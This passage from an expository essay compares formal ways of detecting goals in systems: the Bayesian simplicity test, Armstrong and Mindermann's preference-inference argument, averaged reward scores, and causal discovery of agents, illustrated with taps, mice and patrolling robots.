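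Counting the length of each utility function twice, as Orseau and colleagues suggest, raises the invented goal to 140 bits and puts the device description ahead again. But it also raises an ordinary 40-bit goal to 80 bits, which only ties with the device description. Adding a penalty for agents' planning time would treat the two descriptions more equally. However, perfect play in Go would take so long to compute that "it wants to win" could never be the preferred description of AlphaGo's network.

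### When simplicity isn't enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity can't identify what an agent wants. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents the agent's preferences, and a *planner*, which turns those preferences into actions, well or badly. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. Applied to the neighbour with the umbrella, their argument allows at least three odd explanations:

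- She plans perfectly, and what she wants is to take her umbrella in exactly the situations in which she takes it.
- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her take it in those situations anyway.
- She wants the opposite of what the first explanation proposes, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Each explanation contains her whole policy, so it fits whatever she does in any situation the policy covers. Each is only a few instructions longer than the shortest description of the policy. A more sensible explanation, such as that she likes to stay dry but is forgetful on Mondays, has to produce the same policy, so it can't be much shorter than that description. Preferring simpler explanations therefore favours the sensible one only slightly, if at all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that can't be inferred from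 behaviour alone.

The argument is about which goal an agent has, while the Bayesian test is used to judge whether it has one. The two problems are closely related because an agent that has no goal and follows a fixed policy is effectively a device. The limit on how much simplicity can help also has the same source as the interpreter bound, which is that a short program can turn one kind of description into the other.

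The formal measures reduce the ambiguity by fixing the planner. But in the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the error rate can be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible agents include ones that are nearly always wrong. With two actions, ten moves away from a goal have a likelihood of 1/11, the same as ten moves toward it. With four actions, one of them best, the likelihood of ten wrong moves falls to about 1 in 650,000. The formula can therefore fail to distinguish seeking from avoiding when there are only two options, as unsigned MEG does.

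### Averaging over goals

Xu and Rivera's score averages over random reward functions, whereas MEG picks the one that fits best, so the two treat invented goals differently. Suppose a system meets two situations, has two possible actions in each, and can't influence what it meets next. If random rewards are assigned directly to actions, each of the four deterministic policies is best for a quarter of the reward functions. Choosing actions at random also produces each policy a quarter of the time, so all four score 1, which is neutral. MEG would give all four the maximum score if it could choose from the same reward functions. Neither measure distinguishes between the policies, but a neutral score is less misleading than the maximum.

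Policies can get different scores when rewards attach to places. Suppose a robot in one of two rooms can stay or switch, and each room has a random reward. The best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Two policies do this, one for each room. Each is best for half the reward functions and would be picked at random a quarter of the time, so each scores 2 (one half divided by one quarter). Always staying and always switching score 0, because neither is best for any pair of unequal rewards.

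Giving the robot a score of zero for always switching rooms would be a mistake if it were a security guard on patrol, because no reward for being in a single room can represent the goal of visiting both. The scores also depend on how the analyst draws the rewards. If half the draws made the rooms equally valuable and the robot chose at random between equally good policies, the scores would be 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 0. Averaging is fairer than picking the best fit, but the analyst still decides which goals are available and how common each is.

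### Goals that have to survive an experiment

Causal discovery is the only one of the four methods that tests an invented goal directly. Suppose someone claims that the tap wants a counter to show seven drips. An experimenter could make the counter add two for every drip. A system with that goal would change its dripping if it could learn about the new counter, but the tap drips as before. There is no arrow from the counter's mechanism to the tap's, so the algorithm doesn't label the counter as a utility.

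The method excludes goals that consist only of the system's own actions, because the algorithm checks for arrows between different variables. An analyst might get around this by adding a variable such as "dripped at the seven moments". Kenton and colleagues advise against variables like this, because one variable's value should never rule out a value of another by definition. A counter is acceptable because an experimenter can disconnect it from the drips.

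They offer advice on choosing variables but no procedure. Variables should be logically independent, matter to the analyst, and be clear enough that the analyst knows how to measure and change each one. Choosing variables that matter to the analyst brings the observer's interests back in. As in the thermometer example, if the real utility is left out, its direct cause is labelled as the utility instead. For the mouse on ice, leaving out the cheese would make the mouse's position the utility, and the mouse would seem to want to be in a particular square. That goal is wrong but not arbitrary, because the mouse does adjust its choices to control where it ends up.

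The labels also don't show whether the system wants more or less of something. The algorithm checks whether a policy changes but not in which direction, so a mouse that adapted to avoid cheese would produce the same diagram as one that adapted to get it. The correctness theorem rules out this error by assuming that agents maximise their utility variables. In practice, the experimenter has to check which way the policy changed.

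Other measures could borrow part of this approach by fitting the goal to one set of runs and scoring it on another. That would rule out an invented goal for the random walker, whose average P would return to zero on the new moves, but not for the mouse that always goes left, because the invented utility function already describes what the mouse will do wherever the cheese is. The experimenter would have to change what going left achieves, for example with a trapdoor that sends the mouse to the opposite side. A mouse that wanted cheese only on the left would learn to go right, while a mouse with a habit would keep going left.

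Changing the consequences of going left could not test the claim that the mouse goes left for the sake of going left. Causal discovery excludes that goal by definition, which seems reasonable for a mouse, since the claim predicts nothing beyond the habit itself. But the definition also excludes the goal of someone who dances only for the sake of dancing.
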